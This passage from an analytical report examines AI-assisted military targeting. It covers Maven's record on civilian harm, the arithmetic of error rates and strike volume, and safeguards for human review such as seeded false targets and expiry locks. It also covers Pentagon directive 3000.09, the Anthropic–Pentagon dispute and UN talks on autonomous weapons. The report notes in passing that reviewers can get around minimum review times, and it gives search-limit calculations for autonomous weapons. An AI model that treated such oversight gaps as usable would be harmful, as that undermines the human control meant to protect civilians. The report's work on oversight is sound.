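The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules. Comparing 2018 with April to December 2017, when the rules were already loose but Maven had not arrived, would better separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules, though it would leave even fewer strikes to count.

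The counts are uncertain too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia and that observers may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States, a problem mainly in recent years. The study's minimum of 104 deaths over four years is also higher than the minimum of 91 since 2007 in Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, which counts only better-supported reports, so the study seems to include weaker ones. The US military has confirmed five deaths since 2007. The comparison is still informative if Airwars applied the same standard before and after Maven's arrival.

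So the study makes it hard to believe that early Maven greatly reduced civilian harm, unless looser rules offset the reduction, but it doesn't show that Maven killed more civilians. It also provides little evidence about today's software, since Maven's first models were so often wrong.

### Fewer errors per strike, more errors in total

Even if AI makes each strike safer, it can increase total harm by leading to more strikes. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes and 10 percent hit the wrong target, for 100 errors. AI then halves the error rate to 5 percent, but the air force triples its strikes to 3,000 and makes 150 errors. At the lower error rate, total errors would fall only if it carried out fewer than 2,000 strikes.

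A defender of AI can truthfully say that the error rate fell by half, and a critic can truthfully say that errors rose by half. Who has the better argument depends on what would have happened without the software. If the air force would have carried out 3,000 strikes anyway, it would have made 300 errors, and AI prevented 150 of them. If it would have stopped at 1,000 because it had run out of targets, AI led to 50 more. (The law of proportionality mostly looks at one attack at a time, so it may not catch this increase.)

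The extra strikes could still save civilians if they shortened the war or replaced heavy shelling. But they could be less accurate than the first ones, because an air force probably starts with the targets it is most certain about. If the error rate is 5 percent for the first 1,000 strikes and 10 percent for the other 2,000, there are 250 errors in total.

The weakest part of the case for AI is the claim that commanders will use what they gain from it to be more careful. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that "the benefit that you get from algorithms is speed". The United States and Israel reported hitting more targets in the first 100 hours of the Iran war than the coalition against Islamic State reported in its first six months, according to an Airwars analysis cited in Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Lewis and Ilachinski want armed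 forces to use AI to protect civilians and call what remains to be done "a matter of will", but they write that they don't see any forces choosing new equipment for that purpose. They note that even guided bombs were bought to hit military targets more effectively.

Commanders have sometimes had that will. In January 2011, CNA noticed that several types of operation in Afghanistan were harming civilians at a rising rate. It told the headquarters, which quickly changed how it operated, and the rate came back down. Leaders there believed that civilian deaths strengthened the insurgents, so they had a military reason to be careful. AI could have helped them, but it doesn't give commanders a reason to be careful.

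### The February 2024 strikes

The United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024, after a drone attack had killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Moore said computer vision had helped find the targets. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* also quotes her as saying there had been "more opportunities to target" in the previous 60 to 90 days.

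One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student mentioned earlier, who was standing a few metres away. An alert about people near the car might have saved him.

The military can't say whether AI had any part in his death. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If that is true, neither Central Command nor its critics can tell from its records whether its AI-assisted strikes were safer than its others.

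### Records that would settle the question

To find out whether AI reduces harm, an armed force would have to record for each strike whether software proposed or checked the target or contributed to the casualty estimate, and what the reviewer did with the output. It would also need to investigate the result on the ground, because first reports are a poor substitute. On the day of the Kabul strike, a Central Command spokesman said there were no indications of civilian casualties. But six of nine witnesses later told investigators they had learned almost immediately that civilians might have died, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

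Analysts could then compare similar units with and without the software, under the same rules and against the same kinds of target. They would need the number of strikes and the harm from each, as well as a log of the targets that officers dropped because of a software warning, since any lives AI saves would show up in that log.

A cheaper test could use video of past strikes. The Pentagon has assessed more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from its air war in the Middle East. Engineers could mix surviving footage of those strikes with footage of strikes that harmed nobody, and count the software's correct and false alerts. This would measure what the software can detect, but not whether a commander would have delayed the strike after an alert.

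The US military holds the footage and intelligence files for its strikes, and the Israeli military holds the same kinds of records for Gaza. Marking AI's role in those files looks feasible, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products. Airwars and local journalists can often name the dead, but they can't tell which strikes used AI.

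The public record is getting worse. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 air strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December. The command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025, so anyone repeating the Somalia comparison for these strikes would have to rely largely on local reports.

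## Rules and design measures for keeping human control

A safeguard helps only against the failure it was designed for. If a rule had forced someone to spend half an hour on the Minab target, and the reviewer had spent it reading the old database entry, the school would probably have stayed on the list. The main proposals address different failures:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
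|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates on intelligence | A correct record goes out of date | Analysts to renew records |
| Mandatory vetting | Nobody outside the team checks its sources | Time at the intelligence agencies |
| Display of sources | The reviewer sees only a score | Reading time, some risk to secret sources |
| Seeded false targets | Reviewers stop looking closely | Extra entries to review |
| Minimum review times | Reviewers approve in seconds | Fewer targets a day |
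| Ranges in casualty estimates | One figure hides a small chance of many deaths | Delayed or cancelled strikes |
| Comparison with outcomes | The same estimating error recurs | Investigations on the ground |
| Limits on target type, area and duration | An autonomous weapon meets something nobody foresaw | Missed targets, wasted weapons |
| Ability to abort | Nobody can stop a mistaken attack | A radio link the enemy can jam |

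### Safeguards for identifying targets

Once a target's expiry date passed, the system would lock the target until someone renewed the evidence for it. The reported warnings about the Iranian target list did not lock targets, so commanders could ignore them and proceed. A lock would need an override for emergencies, but the officer who used it would have to sign for it.

How long intelligence should stay valid depends on the target. A radar station may remain unchanged for years, while the people in a house can change overnight. The intelligence behind the Dutch strike at the University of Mosul was seven weeks old, which was within the coalition's limit, but it was apparently out of date.

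For fixed sites, renewal takes fairly little work. If a database holds 5,000 sites and each check takes two hours, renewing every entry four times a year would take 40,000 hours, the full-time work of about 22 analysts. Weekly renewal would take nearly 290 analysts. For houses, it makes more sense to check only the ones a command is about to strike.

Mandatory vetting would take up more of the intelligence agencies' specialists' time per target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reasonably argue that vetting every target would leave too few analysts for the risky ones. A narrower rule could require vetting only for old target entries, buildings near homes and targets that only software has proposed. There seem to be no public figures on how many errors vetting catches, and it will catch few if the agencies only reread the same file.

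The evidence for displaying sources is indirect, because it comes mainly from two experiments that did not test a targeting screen. It rests on comparing the West Point cadets, who could check advice against what they saw, with the people who deferred to a robot that was guessing. A useful display would date each report and show when several reports come from one informant. Some sources are too secret for every reviewer to see, but an agency could still disclose a report's age and whether it is independent of the others.

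Better evidence supports the use of seeded false targets, which are known errors that supervisors slip into the queue. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 percent of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Airports use a similar method, adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure their performance.

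If supervisors add 50 false entries to 1,000 real ones and the reviewers reject 40, the catch rate is about 80 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points. This adds 5 percent to the reviewing work. The false entries have to resemble real mistakes, such as a school under an old military label, because obvious errors, such as a tank at sea, would test very little. They must also never reach a weapon, so starting in exercises would be safest.

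A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but reviewers can get around it by leaving the screen open without examining the target. It also limits output. At 30 minutes per target, 20 reviewers working 12-hour shifts could handle 480 targets a day, and a command that wanted 1,000 would need 42 reviewers. Capping the number of targets per reviewer would limit output in much the same way while letting reviewers spend longer on the hard cases.

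### Safeguards for casualty estimates

Giving commanders a range of casualty estimates changes little unless the rules specify which part of the range to compare with the casualty threshold. If staff still use the average, a building that is usually empty but sometimes shelters 40 people will pass as before. A stricter rule might require at least a 95 percent chance that deaths stay below the threshold, but it would block or delay some strikes that would have killed nobody.

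Comparing forecasts with outcomes would show whether the forecast ranges are reliable. If staff give ranges that should hold 90 percent of the time, about 90 of every 100 outcomes should fall inside them. If only 60 do, the ranges are too narrow.

The best support for this safeguard is CNA's tracking of civilian harm in Afghanistan, which in 2011 led commanders to change how they operated. But the tracking has to include site visits, because aerial video misses so many casualties. Investigators can't visit every site, but they could visit a random sample of those they can reach, as well as the sites of strikes that make the news.

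### Limits on autonomous weapons

Limiting the type of target has the strongest record, as the small number of accidents with the Phalanx gun suggests. But an army that lets its weapons search only for tanks and radars can't use them against soldiers in ordinary lorries, and the enemy may switch to lorries for that reason.

A commander can work out limits on area and duration together. If civilian vehicles that match the target profile enter the area at an average rate of *r* per hour, and the commander will accept a chance *P* that at least one arrives, the longest permissible search is:

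**t = −ln(1 − P) ÷ r**

At one vehicle every two hours and an accepted chance of 5 percent, the search can last about six minutes. Halving the area allows 12 minutes if traffic is evenly spread. On a road with one such vehicle every 20 hours, the search can last about an hour. The formula doesn't account for vehicles already there at launch, and its accuracy depends on the estimate of *r*.

A timer can make a weapon deactivate or destroy itself harmlessly after a set period, even when jamming has cut the radio link and an operator's abort command can't get through. But the timer can't respond to a child climbing out of a targeted lorry, so it can supplement an abort command but not replace it.

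### What US policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban these weapons.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the rule requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but doesn't require manual control of it. An officer who orders a Harpy-type weapon to search a valley for radars for an hour could satisfy the rule without seeing a radar. This flexibility lets one policy cover both a ship's gun and a drone, but makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

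The more concrete requirements concern design and testing. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls. Tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. The *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, also lists a requirement that humans be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

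The Pentagon requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders had read the earlier version of this requirement as a barrier to building such weapons at all, and the 2023 revision was mainly meant to clear up the confusion.

Maven falls outside these requirements because the directive covers weapons, not decision-support systems. Under the directive, a drone that searches for radars may need two senior reviews, while software that proposes 1,000 targets a day for ordinary bombs needs none. The law of war, the rules of engagement and the general duty to check information still apply to strikes on those targets.

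CSIS proposes treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it could bring maps and scheduling tools under a review designed for missiles. It would be more practical to extend the testing and record-keeping rules only to software that nominates targets or supplies casualty estimates.

The revision that President Trump ordered in June was due in early September, but no new text appears to be public. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems should begin operating by 1 October 2027. But the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep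 pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Congress may fill some of the gaps. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would require a way to intervene in or stop an attack, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a database of failures and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though the bill too leaves the details of that judgment open.

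The records would probably help more than the repeated phrase, since investigators could use them to find out which strikes involved AI. But the House version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work as intended, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

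### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude was the first commercial language model cleared for classified networks, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a February statement that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not object to such weapons in principle and accepted that they might one day be important for defence. On this view, a supplier may decline to sell its product for a use it knows is unsafe.

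The Pentagon replied that elected governments and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. Its chief technology officer called it undemocratic for Anthropic to limit military use of Claude. A practical worry is that the two sides could interpret a restriction differently during a war. Just Security notes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition, so a commander could find that a supplier considers a weapon forbidden when the Pentagon considers it semi-autonomous.

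A defence official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which allows weapons to select and engage targets without further human action. If the statement describes current practice, Anthropic's condition would have restricted little of what the Pentagon was doing at the time, and the dispute was mainly about future weapons and who gets to set the limits.

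The administration cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts on the grounds that the company was a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits. In March a judge granted a preliminary injunction, but the chief technology officer said the ban still stood. The legal battle was still going on in June, when a presidential memorandum ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict government use of their AI (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). The memorandum allows limited waivers, and the National Security Agency was already using Anthropic's Mythos model. As of September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

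One company's refusal is a weak safeguard because a military can change suppliers. Anthropic's two conditions did not rule out Claude's reported role in Maven, where it helped produce and rank targets for people to approve. Even if Anthropic had won completely, its conditions would not have required anyone to check the building in Minab.

### The UN talks, the Red Cross and Britain

The UN expert group's "rolling text" is a nonbinding working draft that its chair revises after each round of talks. Earlier versions called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as flexible as the American wording. The version of 5 June 2026 excludes weapons when people have determined the specific target or group of targets. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of advanced technologies, said the United States and Russia had watered down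 a text on autonomous weapons in September, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Governments then took the matter to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The conference's chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding agreement, arguing that existing law already governs these weapons. Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations that would leave open whether the result was binding.

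On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

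Since 2021, the Red Cross has asked for more precise rules. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It wants all other autonomous weapons to be limited in target type, duration, area and number of strikes, used only where there are no civilians, and supervised by people who can switch them off. An inspector could check whether a weapon stayed within a one-hour limit far more easily than whether someone's judgment was "appropriate". The restriction to places without civilians is the most protective of these proposals and the hardest for armies to accept, since much of today's fighting is in towns.

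Neither the UN draft nor these treaty proposals would govern a system like Lavender, which lists people for officers to approve. The Red Cross has made separate recommendations for decision-support software, but they would not be part of the treaty.

British policy covers more of the process. In 2022 the government ruled out weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", and a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI applies to software as well as weapons. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 also promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces can find and strike targets faster. Whether the 2024 directive slows targeting down will depend on how many people are assigned to apply it.

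### When delay costs lives

Any safeguard that delays a strike also gives the enemy more time to act. A launcher that survives because an analyst wanted another image may be used to kill people. The effect of a delay can be estimated, at least roughly.

Suppose an active launcher kills four people an hour on average, and a mistaken strike would kill eight. A ten-minute check would cut the chance that the target is a civilian lorry from 10 percent to 2 percent. On average, the check would prevent 0.64 deaths from a mistaken strike, nearly the same as the 0.6 deaths the delay would allow, given the 90 percent chance that the launcher is real. If the launcher were killing 12 people an hour, the commander should strike at once, but if it had no rockets, she should check.

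This supports rules that vary with urgency. A ship's crew can't spend ten minutes reviewing an incoming missile, and the directive exempts some defensive weapons used in such cases from its senior review. Lack of time is a much weaker objection when the target is a fixed building and the attacker chooses when the war starts, because staff can check the target beforehand.

A related argument is that an opponent may not wait. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy has to account for what adversaries are doing, and Russia's use of drones without radio links shows the concern is real. An army whose drones fail under jamming may lose ground and soldiers to an opponent whose drones keep working. That is a good reason to develop onboard guidance, with limits on where and how long a weapon may search.

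Competition with an enemy is a poor reason to skip checks on a target list, since bombing a school does not slow the enemy. The law also binds each side regardless of what the other does. Michael Horowitz, who helped revise the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons in 2022, expects the military to insist on reliable weapons for its own reasons. He may be right about weapons that could hit the soldiers using them, but soldiers have less reason to notice when a distant strike hits the wrong house.

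### Who is responsible when everyone relied on someone else

The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This doesn't settle which person is responsible.

Suppose engineers test a program honestly and report that 5 percent of its labels are wrong. An analyst accepts a label, assuming someone has checked the imagery. A lawyer accepts the analyst's description, the commander accepts both signatures, and a pilot bombs what turns out to be a clinic. The analyst, lawyer, commander and pilot each relied on someone else whose job was to get that part right.

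Criminal law may not reach the analyst, the commander or the pilot, because an honest mistake about the facts can exclude the intent and knowledge that the Rome Statute generally requires. A commander can be criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes that he should have known about and failed to prevent, but an analyst's honest mistake may not be a crime. The pilot can usually rely on an order that isn't obviously unlawful. American suppliers are also partly protected, because under a 1988 Supreme Court decision a contractor can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of.

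Reliance stops being reasonable once a person has a specific reason for doubt. If the analyst saw a warning that the image was seven years old and approved the target anyway, she may be guilty of dereliction of duty, which under US military law can be based on negligence. If a commander was told that the whole list needed checking and ordered the strikes regardless, the analyst's approval protects him much less. It also offers much less protection to an officer who sets a review quota too high for anyone to check targets carefully.

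Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, even if no individual is guilty, and may owe compensation if they broke the protocol. Several small failures by different people can add up to a breach, because the test is whether the armed force as a whole did everything feasible to verify the target. If it did but still hit a clinic, it broke no rule on verification, and the victims' families may depend on a voluntary payment. Even if there was a breach, the families may not find a court willing to hear their case.

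Some of the safeguards would also make responsibility easier to trace. A signed override identifies who accepted the old intelligence, and a log of sources shows what the reviewer could see. An armed force could also record who approved the software for a particular use and who set its threshold. Staff who expect punishment may hide their mistakes, so people who honestly report near misses to a database need some protection. Someone who promptly reports her own mistake should not be treated like an officer who signed an override of a warning.
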